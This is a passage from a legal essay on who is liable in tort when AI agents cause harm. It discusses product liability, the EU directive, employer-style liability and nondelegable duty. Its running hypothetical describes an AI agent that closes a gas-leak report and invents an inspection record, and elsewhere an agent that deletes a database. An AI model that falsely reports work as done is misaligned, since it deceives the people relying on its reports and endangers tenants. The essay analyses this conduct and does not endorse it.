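It would help the poisoned tenant less. Mobley could use a statute that expressly names legal agents, but no similar statute supports the tenant's negligence claim. Under ordinary tort law, a principal is vicariously liable for physical harm mainly when an employee causes it, and a software company with many customers looks more like an independent contractor than an employee. Mobley also has the advantage of claiming disparate impact, which means that a hiring practice disproportionately excluded a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. Judge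 Lin dismissed his intentional discrimination claims in the same order.

On 16 May 2025, the court in *Mobley v. Workday* (2025) preliminarily approved a collective action on age discrimination, after four more plaintiffs over 40 had joined the case. Mobley could then notify other applicants and invite them to opt in, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* explains. Workday can contest the grouping of applicants again once both sides have exchanged evidence. *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* (2026), from the plaintiffs' lawyers at Wiggins Childs, gives 7 March 2026 as the deadline for joining.

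On 6 March 2026 the court rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination statute does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. It dismissed the disability claim of a plaintiff with cancer and asthma because the complaint did not explain how the software could have detected either condition. It also dismissed claims under California law by people from outside the state, but allowed them to try again. The employment lawyer Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, read the order as changing little. By June Workday was arguing that California's civil rights laws did not apply, a position the judge called "odd" for a California company, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. Later that month she ruled that Workday must face the California claims, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California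 Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone, or whether Workday was in fact the employers' legal agent.

### Extending employer liability by analogy

If the law treats an AI agent as an instrument, a careful deployer is not liable for the agent's accidents. Several scholars would change that by treating the agent as if it were an employee, but only for purposes of compensation.

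*AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) starts from the fact that AI cannot pay damages. Lawyers call a person "judgment-proof" if a court can order them to pay but nobody can collect. Many human employees are close to judgment-proof for a large accident, and employer liability gives the victim someone who can pay. Lior argues that AI is in the same position and that its principal, the human or company behind it, should pay regardless of fault. The principal can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the AI, while the victim can usually do nothing to protect themselves. Lior also considers comparing AI to products, animals and electronic persons, among others, and argues that each comparison still leads to a search for a responsible principal.

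Lior's proposal gives AI none of the rights or duties of a legal agent, which answers the objection that software is not a person. It is harder to say what the principal would be liable for. Vicarious liability does not make a bus company pay when a careful driver has an unavoidable accident, so a court that followed the analogy closely would need to decide whether the AI behaved badly, presumably by asking what a reasonable person would have done in its place. But Lior describes her regime as strict liability for AI accidents, which would be broader than an employer's liability for its staff.

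Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, deals with this question more directly. In Diamantis (2021), in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, he begins with Wanda Holbrook, whom an assembly robot crushed to death at a car plant in 2015. Her husband sued five robotics companies, but he could not make the obvious claim that one of them had killed her. He had to find some earlier careless act that led indirectly to her death. Diamantis suggests that the law could count what an algorithm does as something its company does. Companies already act through their employees, and the usual justification is that a company controls its employees and benefits from their work. He thinks the same justification holds for the algorithms a company runs. (In separate work he asks how a company could have a guilty mind through its software.)

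Under the test proposed in *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022), a company "employs" an algorithm if it exercises substantial control over it and derives substantial benefits from it. The company is then liable for harm the algorithm causes as if a human employee had caused it. Diamantis argues that some companies are already automating work partly to reduce their liability. Schneier makes the same point about incentives, asking why a business would hire human writers, lawyers or doctors if using AI also excused it from responsibility for the AI's mistakes.

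The test would close the no-fault gap in the landlord example. A human employee who did what the AI agent did would have acted wrongfully, so a company that employed the agent would be liable. That leaves the question of which company employed it.

| Party | Control over the AI agent | Benefit from it | Result under the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trained the model and can change it, but does not choose the agent's tasks or tools | Fees for use of the model | Arguable |
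| Integrator | Sets the tools, permissions and approval steps | The landlord's payments for the product | Probably passes |
| Landlord | Chooses the work and the building, can check the results and can stop using the agent | Needs fewer staff hours for repairs | Probably passes |
| Building manager | Gives the day's instruction | Easier work, but no profit from it | Fails |

At least two companies probably pass the test, and the developer might. Diamantis had in mind companies that "design and run" their own algorithms, so a single firm would usually have both the control and the benefit. With AI agents, these functions are often split among several firms. The law on human workers offers a partial answer. Courts have long dealt with employees on loan from one business to another and have sometimes held both businesses liable. Having two defendants who can pay helps the tenant. But the companies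 need to know in advance who will be liable so that they can buy insurance and set prices, and the word "substantial" is too vague for that.

If a court read the test narrowly, the tenant could also be left with no employer to hold liable, because each company might persuade the court that the others had most of the control. That seems less likely than several companies being liable, since a landlord that puts an AI agent in charge of safety reports has made a fairly substantial decision. Lior's own views also show how the answer can vary. Her 2020 article assigned liability to the principal in control. In 2026 she told Axios that the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for companies that host or deploy the models.

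No American court has adopted either proposal. For now, they are arguments a plaintiff could make to a judge willing to depart from the Restatement's comment.

### What counts as a defect

The tenant can bring a product liability claim against the developer and the integrator, but has to show a defect. American courts usually classify defects as the American Law Institute did in its 1998 Restatement on product liability.

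A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, as a cracked bottle does. Liability is truly strict, because it applies however carefully the factory worked. Software copies seldom differ from one another, so the category seems to have little use here. Herbosch proposes to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would spare victims much of the argument about what the developer could reasonably have done. But a developer usually trains its model on the data it meant to use, and every customer receives the same model, so a court could more easily treat inadequate data as a design choice.

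A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. In the original example, the tenant has a strong design-defect claim against the integrator, which had switched off a confirmation step. The safer design plainly existed and would have cost little. To make this claim against the developer, the tenant would need an expert to explain how the company could have trained its model not to record unfinished work as done without making it much less useful. In some states, including California, a plaintiff can instead show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test may help when the failure is simple, but jurors have few settled expectations about AI agents.

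Failure to warn may be the tenant's better claim against the developer. If the developer did not tell the integrator what its tests had shown, and a warning would have led the integrator to keep the confirmation step, the missing warning is a defect that caused the harm. If the developer did warn the integrator, the integrator is the better party to sue. A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" would probably not be enough, because a buyer would not learn from it that the agent may report an inspection that never happened.

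Plaintiffs can sometimes prove a defect without explaining what went wrong. Under the 1998 Restatement, a jury may infer a defect if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not solely the result of other causes. In 2013 a federal judge in California used similar reasoning to let a case go to a jury after an elderly driver's Toyota Camry sped out of control, although the plaintiff's experts could not identify the exact software fault.

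An error is weaker evidence of a defect in an AI agent than in a car. A car without a defect does not ordinarily accelerate by itself, but even the best language models make errors, so a developer will argue that one error does not prove a defect. The plaintiff's best reply is that a product sold to handle safety reports should not invent inspections, even if similar errors might be tolerable in a product for drafting emails. A court that accepted this argument would be inferring a defect from the purpose for which the integrator sold the agent, which again makes the integrator easier to hold liable than the developer.

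### Is an AI agent a product?

These claims work in their strict form only if an AI agent is a product. The 1998 Restatement defines products mainly as tangible things, but includes other items, such as electricity, when people distribute and use them in a similar way. Courts have been reluctant to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two readers became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the contents of a book are not a product. The judges suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed for might count as one.

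Later courts reached conflicting conclusions. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the mother of a murdered man sued over an algorithm that New Jersey courts used to assess the risk of releasing defendants before trial. A federal appeals court held that the algorithm was not a product under the state's statute because nobody distributed it commercially and because it supplied information and recommendations.

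*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) is an important American ruling on a conversational AI product. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI chatbots that played fictional characters. She sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando refused to dismiss most of the case. She held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, rather than from the ideas or expression in the conversations.

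This distinction should help people harmed by AI agents. A chatbot's design can be hard to separate from its words when the words did the damage. But an AI agent that closes a gas report or deletes a database has taken an action rather than expressed an idea. The false inspection record is text, but the tenant's complaint is that the system performed the wrong operation.

Judge Conway also let Garcia proceed against Google as a component maker. A component maker is usually not liable for a finished product that someone else designed badly, but it can be if the component itself is defective or if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product. Garcia had alleged that Google helped to integrate the underlying model. A developer that sells access to a general model and takes no part in the integrator's design could therefore argue that the ruling in *Garcia* does not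 cover it. The tenant would then have to show that the model's tendency to record unfinished work as done was a defect in the component itself.

The ruling decided only that Garcia's allegations were sufficient for the case to proceed, and no appeals court reviewed it because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Rulings on social media show that the law remains unsettled. In June 2025 a New York trial judge let a mother pursue product liability claims against Meta and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, over the death of her son, who had been riding on top of a subway train. A month later an appeals court in the same state dismissed claims against several platforms over a racist mass shooting in Buffalo. It held that the claims were barred by the federal statute that protects websites from liability for other people's content. Companies whose own AI produces the harmful output have a weaker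 claim to that protection. The AI LEAD Act, a bill pending in Congress, would settle the definition by making AI systems products by statute.

### The EU's new directive

The European Union has answered the question by legislation. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, defines software as a product, whether it comes on a device or through the cloud. The directive replaces one from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. Axios asks who should pay when a business builds an AI agent on an open model. Under the directive, a company that builds such a model into a commercial product is liable for the defects the model introduces.

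The maker of the finished product and the maker of a defective component are both liable without proof of fault. In the landlord example, the integrator makes the finished product and the developer makes the component. The landlord is neither, so a tenant would have to sue it under national law. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take into account its ability to keep learning after release. As long as a manufacturer controls the product, it remains responsible for defects that its later updates introduce and for failing to supply security updates.

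Victims often lack evidence. Under the directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The disclosure rule changes more for Europe than it would for the United States, because American plaintiffs already get broad access to a defendant's documents before trial, while plaintiffs in much of Europe do not.

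The court must also presume a defect if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the harm. Once a defect is established, the court presumes causation if the harm is typical of such a defect. For technically complex products, if proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, and the court then presumes whichever the claimant has shown to be likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

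A tenant in Dublin or Munich would be noticeably better off than the one in the American example. In the no-fault variant, the integrator's safeguards would not be a complete defence, because liability depends on how safe the AI agent was, not how careful its makers were. The tenant could argue that inventing a gas inspection is an obvious malfunction. The makers would probably reply that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive keeps this defence, although member states can restrict it. A developer whose own tests had recorded the behaviour could hardly use it.

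The directive is much narrower in the kinds of loss it covers. Only human beings can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes professional data and property that the owner uses exclusively for professional purposes. Pure financial loss, breach of privacy and discrimination are not by themselves grounds for a claim. The outside company with the damaged computers would therefore get nothing under the directive, and neither Mobley nor the Munich publisher could have used it. A companion proposal would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases over a wider range of losses, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

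### Harm that neither route reaches

Purely financial losses are hard to recover in the United States too. Moffatt recovered money because he had dealt with Air Canada and relied on what its chatbot told him, but courts rarely compensate people for lost income alone if they had no dealings with the defendant. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that local businesses could not recover the income they lost when a huge gas leak drove thousands of residents out of the area, because the leak had not injured the businesses or damaged their property. By the same reasoning, if an AI agent only kept the outside company's booking system busy for a week, the company would probably have no negligence claim against anyone it had no dealings with. Product liability has a similar limit.

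A product can cause harm without having a provable defect. Suppose that in the no-fault variant the developer's model was as reliable as any on the market, and all such models occasionally make the same kind of mistake. The tenant could not point to a better design and would have trouble persuading an American jury that the mistake implied a defect. Unless a court accepted the employee analogy, the tenant would bear the loss.

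Neither approach helps much when a claim requires proof of knowledge or intent. Product liability compensates for harm from dangerous goods without requiring a guilty mind, so it cannot establish that a false inspection record was fraudulent. Even if the record were treated as the landlord's own statement, the tenant would still need to prove that the landlord knew it was false or was reckless about its truth.

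Contractors create another difficulty. Suppose the landlord had hired a property management firm to run its repairs, and the firm had chosen and deployed the AI agent. The firm would be the deployer and, under Diamantis's test, the agent's likely employer. The landlord could argue that it hired a reputable contractor and never touched the software. The contractor rule would generally protect the landlord from vicarious liability, and the landlord made no product. If the firm had no money, the tenant would need a reason why the landlord was still responsible for a safe home after handing the repairs to the firm.

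## Nondelegable duty: the rule, its leading cases and its critics

The doctrine of nondelegable duty could supply that reason. A person who owes a nondelegable duty may hire someone else to perform it, but stays liable if that person performs it carelessly. California landowners, for example, owe a nondelegable duty to keep their property reasonably safe. Suppose a landlord there hires a heating engineer who carelessly leaves the boiler leaking carbon monoxide, and a tenant is poisoned. The landlord has to compensate the tenant, even though the landlord chose the engineer carefully and could not have noticed the mistake.

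The name is a little misleading, since the landlord can delegate the work, and usually will, but not the liability. An ordinary duty of care requires people to be careful in what they do themselves, which includes choosing a competent contractor. A nondelegable duty also requires that the contractor be careful.

In the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), Lord Sumption traced the rule to English cases from the 1860s onwards. In one of them, *Hughes v Percival* (1883), a builder working on a house cut into the wall it shared with the house next door, and both houses partly collapsed. Lord Blackburn said the owner had to see that the builder used reasonable skill and care, but did not have to guarantee that the neighbour's wall would come to no harm. The owner could make the builder agree to reimburse him, but the neighbour could still sue the owner.

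### Telling it apart from other kinds of liability

A tenant poisoned through the engineer's mistake might try to sue the landlord on four different grounds.

| Ground | What the tenant must prove | Result if the landlord chose a good independent contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence in choosing a contractor | The landlord was careless in choosing the engineer | Not liable |
| Vicarious liability | The engineer was the landlord's employee and did something wrongful in the course of the job | Not liable |
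| Nondelegable duty | The landlord owed the tenant such a duty, and the engineer performed it carelessly | Liable |
| Strict liability | The harm came from an activity or product that a strict liability rule covers | Liable if such a rule applies, even if the engineer was careful too |

Nondelegable duty is most easily confused with vicarious liability, because both make a careful person liable for someone else's carelessness. *Non-delegable duty and intentional torts* (Foster, 2026) distinguishes them by the relationship a court examines. For vicarious liability, this is the relationship between the hirer and the wrongdoer, and the court usually asks whether the wrongdoer was an employee. For nondelegable duty, it is the relationship between the hirer and the victim.

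Vicarious liability and nondelegable duty also differ in whose duty is breached. An employer can be vicariously liable without breaching any duty of its own. Under a nondelegable duty, the contractor's carelessness puts the hirer in breach of its own duty. The House of Lords suggested in 1995 that a hospital could therefore be liable for poor treatment by a member of staff who personally owed the patient no duty. That possibility matters for AI agents because software cannot owe a duty to anyone.

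The victim normally still has to show that someone was careless, so the liability is not absolute. A school that owes its pupils a nondelegable duty is not liable merely because a child breaks an arm in the playground. Lawyers sometimes call the liability strict because the hirer may have done nothing wrong. However, Foster points out that some statutes require a safe result, not just reasonable care, and a person who owes such a duty can be liable even if the contractor was careful.

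The carelessness must also be in performing the duty itself. If the heating engineer runs over the tenant while parking his van, he has been careless, but not in keeping the building safe, so the tenant would have to sue the engineer rather than the landlord.

### The American categories

American courts often start from the American Law Institute's Restatements of Torts. The second Restatement (1965) lists more than a dozen exceptions to the rule that a hirer is not liable for a contractor's negligence, and the third reorganises them. Four of the exceptions are especially important.

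The peculiar risk rule covers work that the hirer should realise will endanger other people unless somebody takes special precautions. If a shop owner hires a contractor to dig a trench across the pavement and the contractor leaves it unlit at night, a passer-by who falls in can sue the shop owner. The danger has to come from the nature of the work, so the rule does not cover carelessness that could happen on any job, such as speeding on the way to the site.

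Abnormally dangerous work, such as blasting with explosives, is an exception to the rule that the victim must prove the contractor was careless. Anyone who blasts is strictly liable for the damage, even if they hire a contractor to do it.

Another category covers premises that a business opens to others. A department store that hires a firm to maintain its escalators is liable if the firm's careless repair injures a customer. A landlord is similarly liable when a contractor carelessly makes repairs that the landlord owed the tenant.

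The last category covers statutes and regulations that require someone to provide particular safeguards. If the law requires a building owner to install fire doors, the owner cannot escape liability by showing that a contractor installed them badly.

### A driver and her mechanic

The Supreme Court of California's *Maloney v. Rath* (1968) illustrates these categories. Kathleen Maloney had stopped at a traffic light when Ramona Rath's brakes failed and Rath's car hit hers. Rath's mechanic had overhauled the brakes about three months earlier and installed a hydraulic hose so badly that the hose rubbed against a wheel until it burst. He had also inspected the car after another collision, about two weeks before the accident. Rath had no warning of the failure, and only a mechanic would have spotted the problem.

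California law required every car to have working brakes. A driver who broke that rule was presumed negligent unless she showed that she had acted as a sensible driver would. Rath showed this, so Maloney asked the court either to make drivers strictly liable for brake failures or to hold that the duty to maintain brakes was nondelegable.

Chief Justice Roger Traynor rejected strict liability because he could not see how courts would use it to decide who was liable to whom in harder cases. For example, brakes and a brake light might fail in the same accident, or a pedestrian might stumble on broken pavement and cause one driver to swerve into another. Negligence law had answers for such cases, though imperfect ones, and Traynor thought only the legislature could write a full replacement.

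Making the duty nondelegable was a smaller step, because it left those rules in place. Traynor described it as a way to ensure that the person whose activity caused the harm compensates the victim of negligence. He relied on two sections of the second Restatement, one covering activities that threaten death or serious injury unless someone carefully maintains the equipment, and the other covering safeguards required by statute. He also argued that the owner should pay because the owner benefits most from the car, chooses the mechanic, can insist on one with the means to pay and demand reimbursement from him, and can insure against accidents. The court ordered a new trial on the amount of damages only.

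In a companion case, *Clark v. Dziabas*, a brake line had failed where somebody had soldered it. The Supreme Court of California (1968) noted that an expert had called the soldering "very amateurish", but that nobody knew who had done it or when. The court gave the car's owner a chance to prove that the defect existed before he owned the car and that a reasonable inspection would have missed it. If he could, neither he nor his mechanics had been negligent and he had not breached his duty. In these two cases, liability under the nondelegable duty still required carelessness, although the owner had to disprove it because of the presumption.

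### When Congress says nothing

The US Supreme Court was much more cautious in *Meyer v. Holley* (2003). Emma and David Holley, an interracial couple, tried to buy a California house listed by a company called Triad. They alleged that a Triad salesman had prevented the sale because of their race, which the Fair Housing Act forbids. They sued the salesman and Triad, and later David Meyer, Triad's president and only shareholder.

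A federal appeals court held that Meyer could be personally liable for the salesman's conduct even if he had neither authorised it nor taken part in it, partly because the Act's great social importance gave owners and officers a nondelegable duty not to discriminate. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and declined to infer such a duty from Congress's silence. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Congress legislates against a background of ordinary tort rules, so its silence implies ordinary vicarious liability. Under those rules the company is liable for the salesman's conduct, but its owner is not. A nondelegable duty would "go further", because it could make a person liable who had done everything reasonable, whether or not the salesman had authority for what he did.

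Before *Meyer*, many courts had treated the duty not to discriminate in housing as nondelegable. Lawyers have largely stopped making that argument since, but the decision does not fully justify abandoning it. The salesman's principal was Triad, not Meyer, and nothing in the ruling protected Triad. The Court also distinguished an earlier case in which an appeals court had held the owner of a rental property liable for discrimination by the property's manager.

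*Maloney* and *Meyer* can be reconciled. The brake rules in *Maloney* were also statutory, but California's judges were developing their state's own tort law, which they could do without waiting for the legislature. The justices in *Meyer* were interpreting an Act of Congress. A plaintiff who claims a nondelegable duty under a federal statute therefore needs some sign that Congress intended one, but may not need it for an ordinary state negligence claim.

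### Schools and foster homes in England

English courts have focused on people in someone else's care. In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl got into difficulties during a school swimming lesson in Essex and suffered a serious brain injury. She alleged that the swimming teacher and the lifeguard had been negligent. Neither worked for the education authority, which had hired an independent contractor to provide the lessons, so the authority was not vicariously liable. Two lower courts held that it had no nondelegable duty either.

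The UK Supreme Court reversed them in *Woodland*. Leaving aside cases about highways and hazardous work, Lord Sumption identified five features of a nondelegable duty:

1. The victim is a child, a patient or someone else who is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection.
2. An existing relationship places the victim in the defendant's custody or care, and a court can infer from it that the defendant took on a positive duty to protect the victim.
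3. The victim has no control over how the defendant performs that duty, including whom it hires.
4. The defendant has delegated an essential part of the duty to a contractor, together with the control over the victim that goes with it.
5. The contractor was careless in that very task, and not in something incidental to it.

A swimming lesson in school hours fits all five, because teaching is the school's own job and the children have to obey the swimming teacher. Lord Sumption gave examples that do not fit. A school is not liable for a careless bus driver or for a zoo its pupils visit, because it has not handed over its control of the children. An education authority that only has to arrange transport is not liable for the taxi firm it hires.

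The UK Supreme Court rejected a nondelegable duty in *Armes v Nottinghamshire County Council* (2017), where a council had placed a child in its care with foster parents, who abused her. The council itself had not been careless. Lord Reed held that its duty was to arrange and monitor the child's daily care, not to provide it, as the barrister Evans (2017) explains in a note on the case. A duty to ensure that foster parents took reasonable care would have been "too broad" (quoted in Family Law). The claimant still won, because the court held the council vicariously liable for the foster parents.

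This distinction can be hard to apply. A council with legal responsibility for a child could plausibly say either that it provides care through foster parents or that it arranges for them to provide care. Whether the council has a nondelegable duty depends on which description is used, and *Woodland* gives only limited help in choosing between them.

### Intentional wrongs in Australia

If a nondelegable duty is a duty to ensure that others take care, it is unclear whether it covers harm they do on purpose. Australia's highest court held that it does not in *New South Wales v Lepore* (2003), which concerned the sexual abuse of pupils by teachers. Four judges thought that including intentional crimes would turn a duty of care into a guarantee of pupils' safety. Justice Michael McHugh disagreed, reasoning that the state had a duty to protect its pupils and breached it when a teacher assaulted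 one.

Under *Lepore*, a school could be liable under this doctrine if a teacher carelessly allowed a stranger to abuse a child, but not if the teacher was the abuser. In *Armes*, Lord Reed said that such a result "can hardly be right".

On 11 February 2026, a majority of the High Court of Australia overruled *Lepore* on this point in *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church* (2026). In 1969 a Catholic priest, Ronald Pickin, sexually abused a 13-year-old boy, whom the court called AA. Pickin taught scripture at AA's state school and invited him and other boys to his house on Friday nights. A trial judge found the diocese vicariously liable and awarded him A$636,480. Soon afterwards the High Court held in *Bird v DP* (2024) that vicarious liability requires an employment relationship, which priests do not usually have. The New South Wales Court of Appeal then ruled against AA, partly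 because it was bound by *Lepore* on nondelegable duty.

The majority compared the diocese to a school. The diocese had put Pickin in a role that required him to form close relationships with children, and it alone was in a position to supervise him. It therefore had a duty to ensure that children received reasonable care while they were under a priest's care or control as a result of his work. Deliberately injuring a child in one's care is plainly a failure to take reasonable care of that child, so Pickin's crimes put the diocese in breach. AA did not have to show what the diocese should have done differently. The court reduced his damages to A$335,960 because a state statute limited them.

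The majority also answered the objection that this makes institutions insurers. An insurer pays whenever the insured loss occurs, whereas a school pays only if it or the person it put in charge failed to take reasonable care, and only to someone for whose safety it had already taken responsibility. This is a fair answer for most accidents, but it would reassure few institutions facing abuse claims, because abuse always counts as a failure to take care.

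### Vicarious liability by another name?

Critics have long said that courts use the doctrine to impose vicarious liability where the rules on vicarious liability do not allow it. The second Restatement lends support to this criticism in its introductory note to the categories of nondelegable duty, which describes them as rules of vicarious liability that do not rest on any negligence by the hirer. The third Restatement also classifies them as vicarious liability.

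History partly supports the critics. English courts once barred injured workers from suing their employer over a fellow worker's negligence. In 1937 the House of Lords avoided that rule by holding that the employer had a personal duty to provide a safe system of work. More recently, English and Australian courts have used different doctrines to compensate victims of abuse. In the English case, *Armes*, the nondelegable duty claim failed but the vicarious liability claim succeeded, because English courts extend vicarious liability to relationships similar to employment. In the Australian case, *AA*, the nondelegable duty claim succeeded and the vicarious liability claim failed. If courts can use either doctrine to reach the same result, the difference between them starts to look like one of name only.

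Foster replies that recent High Court judgments treat nondelegable duty and vicarious liability as separate forms of liability. Those judgments show how Australian judges classify the doctrines, but not whether the classification is sound. A more persuasive argument is that the doctrines lead to different results in many ordinary cases. A school is vicariously liable if its employed caretaker carelessly injures a passer-by while working, but the passer-by cannot rely on the school's nondelegable duty, which it owes to its pupils. A pupil injured by a contractor can rely on that duty, even though the school would not be vicariously liable.

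So the doctrines are not identical. More importantly, though, the critics are right that saying a careful hirer has breached its own duty does not explain why it should have had such a demanding duty.

### The search for a common principle

Glanville Williams, a Welsh legal scholar, complained in *Liability for Independent Contractors* (1956) that judges declared duties to be nondelegable without explaining why. Lord Sumption thought this unfair to the judges in the hospital cases, whose reasons were fairly clear from the facts. A hospital accepts patients who need its care and do not choose its staff. But he conceded that English law has no single theory of these duties. He also thought many of the cases on hazardous work depended on arbitrary distinctions between ordinary and extraordinary dangers.

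In a 2007 article that Foster quotes, John Murphy, another legal scholar, wrote that the only necessary legal connection between nondelegable duties is that they all involve "an affirmative duty arising out of an assumed responsibility". Some judges have had similar doubts. Justice Michael Kirby of the High Court of Australia called the recognised examples an "odd collection" and thought it would be surprising if there were no others.

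In *AA*, Justice James Edelman tried to build a general theory on assumed responsibility. He argued that the law imposes some duties on everyone, such as the duty not to injure others carelessly, while people take on other duties by what they say or do. The extent of an assumed duty depends on what the person undertook. Someone may undertake only to be careful, or to ensure that whoever does the work takes care. On this view, a nondelegable duty resembles a contractual promise. Lord Sumption drew the same comparison, observing that a fee-paying school would ordinarily be liable in contract for its swimming teacher's carelessness. He saw no good reason to treat a state school differently because parents do not pay.

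The theory that nondelegable duties rest on undertakings works well for hospitals and schools, but less well elsewhere. The diocese never told AA's parents that it would answer for its priests. The court inferred an undertaking from the position the diocese had given Pickin, so "assumed" partly means that the judges thought the diocese ought to be responsible. *Maloney* is even harder to explain, because Ramona Rath had undertaken nothing towards the driver in front of her. The California court held her liable because defective brakes can kill people. Most of the American categories are closer to *Maloney* than to *Woodland*, so the theory leaves much of American law unexplained.

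The victim's dependence better explains some of these cases. Parents must send their children to school and seldom know which contractors it uses, whereas the school can check them. A tenant cannot choose the landlord's heating engineer. Another driver has no relationship with Rath, but cannot inspect her brakes either. Dependence alone would make the duty too broad, however, since almost every accident victim depends on strangers to be careful. Courts still need a special relationship, a serious danger or a statute to decide which victims the duty protects.

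The judges who agreed on the result in *AA* disagreed about the basis of the duty. Three of them described it as a special duty within negligence law, limited to reasonably foreseeable harm. Justice Michelle Gordon thought that it did not necessarily belong to negligence, and that foreseeability was irrelevant to whether the duty existed, although it could affect whether someone had breached it.

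### How far courts can stretch the doctrine

Critics fear that, without an agreed principle, judges will add new categories whenever a victim deserves sympathy and the contractor cannot pay. Lord Sumption said the main problem in this area was to prevent "the exception from eating up the rule". According to a comment in the second Restatement, exceptions have already eroded the rule protecting hirers so far that it is general only in the sense that courts apply it when they find no good reason to depart from it.

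Results can also be hard to predict. An Australian court held in 2011 that a school had a nondelegable duty to a pupil taking skiing lessons from an outside instructor. In 2024 another Australian court refused to recognise such a duty to a disabled pupil who was hurt at a riding activity during school hours. Foster thinks the later decision was wrong because the cases were so similar. A school's insurer would have had difficulty distinguishing them in advance.

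But courts have sometimes narrowed the doctrine. In *Privette* (California, 1993), the court held that a contractor's own employees could not sue the hirer under the peculiar-risk category if workers' compensation covered their injuries. The courts in *Meyer* and *Armes* refused to extend nondelegable duties to new situations. Judges have more freedom here than the critics would like, but they have not always used it to help victims.

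The practical case for the doctrine is that the hirer can choose the contractor, insure against mistakes and recover what it paid in damages if the contractor was to blame. A hirer can take precautions even against intentional wrongs. McHugh suggested in *Lepore* that schools could look for warning signs, make unannounced inspections and forbid teachers to see pupils alone.

These reasons are much stronger for a company than for Rath, who could hardly have audited her local garage. They are also stronger for future cases than for the one in which a court first recognises the duty. After *AA*, a diocese can supervise its priests more closely and buy suitable insurance, but it is too late to do either for events in 1969. A contractor may also be less careful if someone else is expected to pay. In *Meyer*, the US Supreme Court cited an article by Alan Sykes arguing that wider vicarious liability,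 or shifting liability through insurance, can weaken the incentives of the person who does the work.

Reimbursement is also worth nothing if the contractor is insolvent. The loss must then fall on either a careful hirer or an innocent victim. The hirer at least picked the contractor and could have asked for proof of insurance, while a tenant, a pupil or the driver in front could have done neither.

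## Whether a nondelegable duty can cover work done by an AI agent

In the leading cases on nondelegable duty, the person who did wrong was always human: a builder, a mechanic, a priest. A deployer that gives the same kind of work to an AI agent may have no such person to blame, and neither may the victim. The argument for holding the deployer liable anyway runs as follows:

1. The deployer owes the victim a nondelegable duty.
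2. It entrusted the performance of that duty to an AI agent.
3. The performance fell below reasonable care.
4. The deployer is therefore liable, however carefully it chose the AI agent.

If the landlord's building is in California, the landlord owes the tenant a nondelegable duty to keep it reasonably safe. That duty includes dealing with a carbon monoxide report, which the landlord left to an AI agent. The agent closed the report and invented an inspection. A human caretaker who did the same would have been careless. If the argument works, the landlord owes the tenant $2 million, even if the landlord compared ten products and bought the best one.

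The tenant would need to sue only the landlord and could leave the landlord to pursue the integrator and the developer. But each of the three premises can be disputed.

### An English answer for hospitals

The clearest application of the doctrine to AI is in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published it in July 2026. It does not bind judges. The consultation draft did not discuss nondelegable duties, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve, but the final version does.

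The taskforce gives the example of an NHS trust (a public body that runs hospitals) that buys an AI diagnostic tool from another company. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer. The barrister Mandagere explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) that this is because diagnosis is an integral part of the healthcare the trust has taken responsibility for providing. According to *UKJT publishes its final statement* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce's view is that someone who owes a nondelegable duty is likely to be liable even if they were not negligent in allowing the use of AI.

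Other lawyers describe the trust's position more cautiously. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) emphasises that the trust must deploy only appropriate tools and train its clinicians, which sounds more like ordinary negligence. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) adds that nondelegable duties are rare and that, under *Woodland*, the hirer is liable for a contractor's negligence. In the NHS example the defect is the developer's fault, so the example does not settle whether the trust would be liable if the developer had also been careful.

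There is less American authority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, October 2026) reported that no court had yet ruled on an AI agent's act as such. Case law is sparse even in medicine, where software has been in use for decades. *Understanding Liability Risk Healthcare AI* (Guha and Mello) reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* still reports little case law on duty, causation or the division of liability when patients sue over AI tools.

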